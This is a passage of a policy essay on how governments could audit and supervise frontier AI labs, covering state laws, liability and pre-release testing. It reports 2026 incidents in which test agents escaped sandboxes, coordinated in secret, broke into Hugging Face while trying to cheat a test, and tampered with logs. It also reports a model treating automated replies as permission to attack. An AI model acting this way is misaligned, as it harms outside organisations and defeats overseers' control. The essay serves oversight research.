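If a lab's best model has a two-hour horizon when the auditors leave, and that horizon doubles every four months, annual auditors would return to a model with a 16-hour horizon. Quarterly auditors would find a horizon of about 3.4 hours, and auditors who returned after 45 days would find one of 2.6 hours. The safeguards that the annual auditors approved might have been designed for an assistant that someone checks several times a day, but would now apply to an agent that works through the night.

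METR's measure is based mostly on self-contained software problems that can be scored clearly, unlike a lot of real work. A model that fails half the time may be no use for a job where mistakes have serious consequences. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026, so the recent trend is hard to interpret. Most importantly, a model that completes tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. A government can use the calculation to estimate how outdated an audit could become, but not to determine what interval between audits is safe.

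Checking also takes time, and if auditors need two months to finish their report, the horizon will have grown by a factor of about 1.4 before anyone reads it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They give an example from OpenAI, where engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An annual audit, or a quarterly one with unlucky timing, could have arrived long after that episode was over.

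More frequent audits can't fully solve this. If a thorough examination takes 60 days, then on a 45-day cycle each one would start before the last had finished. It seems better to have a small team that follows the lab all the time, with a fuller examination whenever something important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar pattern for disclosure. A lab would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, and also whenever it made a major decision likely to increase them substantially.

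### What recurs in the state laws

The frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois each impose some recurring duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, finalized in March 2026, requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, but adds a state oversight office. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an outside audit.

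| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | Yearly review of the safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use, every three months by default | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Yearly update of the safety framework; regular summaries of risk from internal use; annual audit from 2028 |
| When something changes | Report on each new or substantially modified model | The same, plus a new disclosure statement after a material change | Report on each new or substantially modified model |
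| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside examiner | None | State office | Auditor hired by the developer |

California's law is the closest of the three to a rule made once. The lab keeps sending documents, but the law does not assign an outside body to enter the lab and check their accuracy.

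Illinois goes further, in what Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't need an audit until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether the lab complied with the law, which largely means whether it followed a safety framework that it wrote itself. A lab with a modest framework could pass easily. Audits are also a year apart, so the eightfold growth shown in the table could occur between them.

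New York has come closest to creating a supervisor. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state's new office can write its own rules and sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Government Technology reports that the office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its required share. The office decides what information the statement must contain, so it can change its questions as the technology changes.

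Two years between statements is long enough for six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, at the four-month rate. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the duty to file again after a "material change". If the office reads that phrase broadly, labs will be in contact with it several times a year, but under a narrow reading the statement could become a routine form. The law isn't in force yet, so nobody knows which reading the office will adopt.

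All three states leave a gap that a federal framework could fill. Anthropic has proposed a framework that would require risk reports at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the lab, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Reporting every six months is better than every year, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it would still grow 2.8 times between reports.

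### Overseeing the company or each model

A legislature also has to decide what triggers oversight. In a model-based system, duties begin when a particular model crosses a threshold, usually for the amount of computation used to train it. In a company-based system, they begin when the company crosses a threshold, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

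The model-based approach has practical advantages. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that training computation is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold spares small developers. For several years, training computation was also a good indicator of a model's capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict how capable a company's next model would be from the chips and energy the company was buying.

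That became harder in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it has longer to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the method that gives the lower total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed run twice if it had to start again.

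Some dangers don't come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign spy steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a highly capable agent that knows little about biology with a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data, creating a risk that neither posed alone. An inspector limited to examining one model at a time might miss all of these.

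Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. Bad management usually can't make a pill more dangerous after a company has shipped it, but a bank's failures can make a safe product risky overnight. A model that runs on a lab's own computers is more like the bank's product, because the lab can change its safeguards, connect it to new tools or stop monitoring its users at any time after release.

Regulators could catch a company that split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot. The spread of dangerous capabilities is a more serious problem, because if a small company could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would not cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit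 they have no very good answer to this.

The company is a better starting point for continuing oversight than the model, because a model may be obsolete within months. Some powers, such as the power to delay a release, can still apply to particular models. A government would also need some model-based rules for dangerous systems built outside the big labs. California already combines the two approaches by placing its heavier duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

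### The problem of discretion

The main objection to supervision is that it makes the law unpredictable. A lab could follow every published requirement and still face a demand it could not have foreseen, while a different examiner treated a rival more leniently. An official with the discretion to obstruct a launch can also ask for something unrelated in return for letting it proceed, and a company with a lot of money at stake may find it cheaper to agree than to argue.

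Bank supervision shows how this leverage works. Agencies can withhold approval of a merger because they doubt a bank's management. Tarullo observes that banks may address supervisors' complaints much more diligently while a merger is pending, because mergers are often urgent. That is useful when the complaint is sound, but the pressure would work just as well for an unreasonable demand. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, labs face the uncertainty of supervision without its legal limits.

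Supporters of supervision can reply that the law can limit discretion without abolishing it. For example, the authority could publish the standards it applies. Tarullo thinks bank supervisors should protect the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve, without quietly raising it or steering banks away from lawful business that doesn't affect safety. Similarly, an AI examiner could be allowed to ask any relevant question but have to cite a published standard to demand a change.

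Requiring written reasons is another limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a lab to commit in advance to what it must finish before its next major step. The supervisor would check whether the lab had done so, record the evidence and reasons, and publish any decision to override the condition. They rightly point out that rules "relocate" discretion, because somebody still has to define the trigger and decide whether a company has reached it. Under a fixed threshold for training runs, for example, officials still argue about what counts as one run.

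Finally, the company could ask someone else to review the decision. A proposal in Lawfare would give the job of regulating frontier labs to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. A lab could appeal the body's decisions to a government agency and then to a federal court.

I find this reply convincing for formal orders but much less so for informal pressure.

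When officials only hint that a lab should delay, the lab has no order to appeal. "Voluntary" testing has the same problem. A statute could help by requiring officials to put any request for a delay in writing, and by making the request lapse after a fixed number of days unless they issue a formal order.

Limits can also go too far. Tarullo warns that when banking agencies try to systematise what their supervisors do, they may discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful. An examiner who had to follow a checklist might visit the lab that restarts its agents every 23 hours, confirm that none had run for more than 24, and not question the restarts.

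## The safety argument for keeping a government involved

Supervision gives officials discretion they could misuse, so its supporters need a good reason to accept that risk. Their main reason is safety, and the argument has four premises.

1. A frontier lab can seriously harm people who have no part in its decisions.
2. Competition keeps any one lab from slowing down enough on its own.
3. Outsiders can't judge how safe a lab is from the lab's own statements.
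4. A government can do things that a lab can't. It can bind every competitor at once, share secret information about threats, and help defend the labs against theft by other states.

If all four claims are true, leaving everything to the labs would mean accepting a danger that only a government could reduce. The argument also assumes that officials would do more good than harm with their powers, which depends on how the law limits those powers.

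The most useful evidence comes from a series of accidents in 2026, when models under test broke into real companies' computers.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Without being told to, some agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

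Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 acted against Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for its live systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hostile actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*. The only customer content the agents reached was the test solutions, stored in five datasets.

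The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer the test asked for, but their reasoning shows they mistakenly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test didn't check this.

The table combines OpenAI's two accounts of who noticed what.

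| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this around that date |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software store | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Staff found the takeover and shut the system down; tests resumed on 7 July |
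| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and built a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's accounts show |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July |

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face and told the company. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day, 56 days after its agents had first reached the internet this way.

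Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The earliest of the first three dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and in one of the three a malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

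The problem continued after OpenAI announced its fixes. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet controls and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within days.

### Harm to people outside the lab

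These incidents show that a lab can harm outsiders even without releasing a model. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, but it had to deal with the intrusion. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

There is evidence of similar behaviour at other labs. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes or hiding what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and private information to that study.

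It's much less clear that the harm would be serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that nobody was hurt in the July incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that agents' capabilities grow faster than labs teach them to behave and faster than other companies improve their defences. Both assumptions are plausible, but one incident can't establish either.

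Some people inside the labs are much more pessimistic. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", according to AP. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Both know the technology well, but there is no track record to check such estimates against.

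A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly was more cautious in September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of its brief, the panel sees the July incident as an early warning of one way that people could lose control of AI, and says that stopping it doesn't show that people could control more capable systems. The evidence therefore supports the claim that labs can harm outsiders, but how large that harm is likely to be remains a matter of judgement.

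### Would liability do the job better?

If the problem is that the harm falls on outsiders, the simplest remedy may be to make the labs pay for it. Senator Josh Hawley proposed this in September 2026, under the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". MeriTalk reported that his legislation would make companies liable for the actions of agents they design recklessly, and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and didn't create reasonable safeguards.

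One advantage of liability over supervision is that officials don't need to understand the models or decide which precautions are best. The company knows the most about its own systems, and liability gives it a financial reason to choose the right precautions. Liability would also suit a case like Hugging Face's fairly well, because the victim and culprit are known and a court could estimate the losses.

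Legal liability works less well for the very large harms that worry Amodei. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a $2 billion precaution would prevent it. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the lab could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill is $1 billion, and it would save money by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, though there are also limits to what insurers can pay.

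Hawley's criminal penalties partly answer this objection, because an executive can fear prison even when the company can't pay. But the penalties depend on what the company knew. A lab that searched 141,000 test records for break-ins, as Anthropic did, would be creating evidence against itself, while a lab that never looked could claim ignorance. A prosecutor might still call the failure to look reckless, but the law would have to avoid rewarding labs for it.

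Victims would also have trouble proving their case. Hugging Face learned from OpenAI whose agents had attacked it, and the records that explained the attack were on OpenAI's computers. A victim of a less forthcoming lab might never find out whom to sue.

In his follow-up essay, Amodei argues for both regulation and liability, and says that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This seems right, since regulation and liability make each other more useful. An overseer's records could help a victim prove that a lab was reckless, and the threat of a lawsuit gives labs a reason to be careful about dangers the overseer hasn't noticed.

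### Can a lab slow down alone?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

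Amodei went further in September and wrote that the industry must slow down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have more to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

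Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by committing to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

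Anthropic's own change of policy is better evidence of competitive pressure than essays on the subject. In February 2026 the company withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic dropped the pledge even though it had a reason to keep it, since it recruits staff partly on its reputation for caution.

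Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. The labs might instead be in an assurance game, in which each would prefer to slow down if it were sure the other would too. The table ranks the outcomes for one of two labs, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

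| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs slow down | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races while its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| This lab slows down while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

How much a government has to do depends on which game the labs are playing. In an assurance game, reliable inspection might be enough, because a lab that can see its rival slowing down prefers to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same lab would take the opportunity to get ahead, so somebody has to punish it for racing.

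Public statements can't show which game the labs are playing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and matched his commitment on outside evaluators, which fits the assurance game. But a lab that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe that everyone was slowing down. With five or more labs, one that refuses to slow down may be enough to start the others racing again.

The labs did slow down by themselves several times in 2026.

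- OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.
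- OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses disprove the strongest form of the premise, that competition stops any lab from slowing down alone. The cancelled release is the best example, since OpenAI presumably gave up sales.

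But the labs also had their own reasons to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, so the company was protecting itself as well as the public. Two weeks is also only about a ninth of the four months that models' time horizons have recently taken to double. No lab has given up anything close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

A lab's claim that competition forces it to hurry deserves some suspicion, because the lab can also use it as an excuse for hurrying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. Labs can clearly pause for a few weeks after a scare. Anthropic's retreat in February is a good reason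 to think that competition rules out a long slowdown, though this is still a judgement.

### Can outsiders trust what a lab tells them?

The July incident suggests that a lab may give false assurances without lying, because its leaders may not know what other teams have found. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was, although another team had seen both the board and the internet access in late May. If someone had asked those leaders on 7 July whether their test environment was secure, they could have given an honest answer that was badly wrong.

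The early public accounts were incomplete too. In July, OpenAI said that its models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. The public did not learn until 26 August that most agents already had the answers and that staff had seen warning signs in May. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that, in the meantime, executives at other AI companies were pressing for details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing.

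OpenAI did let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The researchers found that the agents had worked out a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. Agents had also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title. Such tampering should worry any overseer who plans to rely on a lab's records.

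The same evidence could equally support the view that labs already police themselves, as President Trump has encouraged them to do. OpenAI published an embarrassing report and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed break-ins that might otherwise have stayed unknown. OpenAI also disclosed the September incident within days, compared with weeks for the earlier ones.

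However, the labs chose what to disclose and when. The public learned of the May warning signs only after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion and OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have reported the signs if its agents had never reached another company. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, but a lab can still refuse them access.

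The evidence supports this premise well. Even an honest lab can tell the public only what its leaders have understood, and in 2026 leaders sometimes understood much less than their staff had seen.

### Would a government overseer have caught it sooner?

A government that only tested models before release would almost certainly have missed the July incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. An overseer would have needed regular access to the lab's internal incident records, which would have given it three chances to step in.

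The first was in late May. If the law had required labs to report within 15 days whenever a model got unauthorised access to the internet, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the information did not reach the right people inside OpenAI, so it might not have reached a government either. A legal duty would at least have given the team that saw the activity a reason to report it.

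The second was on 27 June, when on-call staff had linked the suspicious activity to the test and decided not to stop it. An examiner with no interest in finishing the test on time might have questioned that decision. But the staff knew their systems much better than an examiner would, so the examiner might have accepted their explanation.

An overseer's best chance to intervene came on 5 July. By then, staff knew that somebody or something had taken administrator control of an internal system, and the tests resumed only two days later. An overseer could reasonably have asked for a full explanation before the restart. It could also have asked OpenAI to apply the safeguards that monitor its public products. According to the company's technical report, those safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

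An overseer could probably have done very little once the attack was under way. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work in Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. Even a rule requiring a report within 24 hours would have been too slow.

There is also good reason to doubt that more information would have been enough. METR had published its 44 incidents in May, so labs and officials already had a general warning that agents could escape from sandboxes, but the tests continued. The warning signs at OpenAI are also easier to recognise now than they were among the other alerts a large company receives. A full-time overseer would probably have improved the odds of catching the problem on 5 July, but nobody can show that it would have prevented the break-in.

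### What only a government can do

A government can impose the same limits on every lab in its territory, so no lab loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying them. The labs could try to agree on shared limits themselves, but they would need protection from competition law, and Hawley flatly opposes giving them that protection. He also objects to letting the companies write their own regulations. A legislature could avoid both problems by setting the limits itself, though those limits wouldn't bind labs in other countries.

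Governments also know things that labs can't easily find out. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign spy service is trying to recruit one of a lab's engineers. Such warnings are secret, so outsiders have to take their value largely on trust.

The 2026 incidents are a more visible example of how sharing information could help. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations since April, but the company found out only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If OpenAI had reported its problem to a government in early June, officials could have told the other labs to check for similar ones, and Anthropic might have found its cases weeks earlier. Labs have less reason to volunteer such news to their competitors.

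Labs may also need help preventing theft by other states, as RAND's warning about stolen model weights suggests. But security agencies could advise a lab on its defences, or warn it about spies, without having any power over its models. These benefits support cooperation between labs and governments. The only tasks that clearly require legal authority are binding every competitor and making labs answer questions they would rather avoid.

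A government with these abilities may still use them badly, and critics doubt that officials have the skill to use them well. The American testing centre has a small budget. Governments are also slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

The skill that officials need depends on the job. Three capable people learned a lot about the July incident in six days, and a government could hire or contract a team of that size for each lab. Officials don't need to understand AI better than the lab does to ask why tests had resumed so soon after an agent took over an internal system. An overseer could usefully check whether a lab has investigated its accidents and kept its promises.

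Neither governments nor labs can reliably predict whether a much more capable model will be safe. Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Government scientists would have the same gap in knowledge, less access to the models and usually lower pay. If they approved a model anyway, other companies might give it more access to their systems than the evidence justified.

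## What overseers get to see

The value of an official approval depends on what the officials could see before they gave it. An overseer can have access to information about a lab without the power to act on it, and vice versa. Staff from METR now work inside Anthropic and can read much of what its own risk teams read, but they can't order the company to do anything. The US government showed that it had power over Anthropic's Fable 5 model when it restricted access to it in June 2026. But according to The Cairo Review, the government gave no evidence for its belief that users could bypass the model's safeguards, so outsiders couldn't tell how much officials knew.

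OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a law that would give the government access without the power to block a release. The most capable models would have to go through a government evaluation before public release, once the federal testing centre had enough staff. The centre could recommend changes, and the lab would publish the findings along with its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the lab could go ahead without it. The government's influence would come entirely from what it learned and made public. That might make a lab fix an embarrassing problem, but a lab in a close race could publish the bad result and release the model anyway.

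### Forms of access

The table lists the main forms of access, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Form | Who sees the information | Stage of a model's life | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Everyone | Usually release, or a fixed date | Anything the lab keeps secret or hasn't noticed |
| Confidential filings | A public authority, or an evaluator under contract | Any stage the questions cover, including internal use | Whatever nobody asked about |
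| Incident reports | A public authority, and sometimes the public later | After something has gone wrong | Incidents that the lab missed or didn't count |
| Pre-release testing | Government or private testers | Usually the last weeks before release | Most of the training, internal use and company procedures |
| Embedded evaluators | A small team inside the lab | Potentially every stage | Whatever the contract excludes |

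Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how far a published report can differ from a confidential one. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

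METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nothing in the public version was clearly false, but its readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

A confidential filing gives a lab less reason to choose its words for the public. The lab still writes the answers, though, and an authority that asks the wrong questions may learn little.

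What labs must report depends on how the law defines an incident. OpenAI's proposal covers critical incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI never released it. The definition matters because nobody outside the labs knows how many incidents there have been. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public has no complete record against which to check that claim.

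### How testing before release works

In a typical pre-release test, the lab keeps the model's weights on its own computers and lets the testers connect to the model. In June, for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR use the final version and a "railfree" version, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

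Overseers can learn what ordinary users will encounter by testing a model's final version. If they also get a version without safeguards, they can find out what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards. Reading the chain of thought can reveal that a model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test.

Testers also benefit from seeing a model early. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions and release candidates of its o3 model. It named the American and British government institutes among the bodies it worked with. An early version gives testers more time, but they still need the final one because later training can change the model's behaviour.

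The public knows little about how CAISI's voluntary agreements with the labs work. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department took down a web page about the three newest agreements shortly after posting it. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't follow what its newer evaluations find. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data.

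### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI still publishes many of its results. One of its recent tests of OpenAI's models examined what a model would do without being told to, and another examined what it could do if asked.

After the summer's break-ins, the institute used the September test to find out whether GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would attack systems outside the limits of a security exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the design. The testers asked the model only to complete the exercise. Other language models simulated its surroundings by making up a response to each of its actions, so nothing it did could reach a real system. The testers also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

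Testers counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. It still occasionally completed an attack after the testers made the limits explicit in its instructions.

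GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. This should worry a lab that counts on its agents to ask before doing something risky, since asking didn't reliably stop the model.

UK AISI suggested that labs might need isolation and monitoring as well as filters. It published the results on 28 September, but OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but the public could not weigh them before the release.

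The December test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike in earlier exercises, UK AISI planted no route for an attacker to find, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's defences. The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

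| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved it | – | – |

The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4 times in five months, so a test can become too easy while its designers are still building it.

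Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, one standard protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed. A larger budget or a human guide might have improved their results.

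The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It added that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The British government thus used its access to warn possible victims, which required no power over OpenAI.

### The June 2026 executive order

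President Trump's order of 2 June set up a separate route for the US government to get early access to AI models. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the original order could hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

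The early-access route in the order published by the White House covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

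A developer that chooses to take part goes through these steps.

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and security requirements apply to this access.
3. It works with the government to choose the partners that get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

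The 30-day period ends when the lab releases the model to partners, although some accounts say it ends at the public release. If a lab planned to give a model to hospitals and banks on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could get access on 2 August, 60 days before the public.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observes that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions. Congress could later make the same process compulsory without creating many new institutions.

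The agencies had until 1 August to design the process. The order doesn't require them to publish the threshold, the names of covered models or any test results, so the public has little basis for judging whether the process works. The dispute over Fable 5, soon after the order, gives some evidence of how officials learn of problems. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. The government and the companies then seem to have improvised a decision. Cloud companies could therefore be another source of information for overseers, though Amazon has its own commercial interests in the AI market.

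### Evaluators inside the labs

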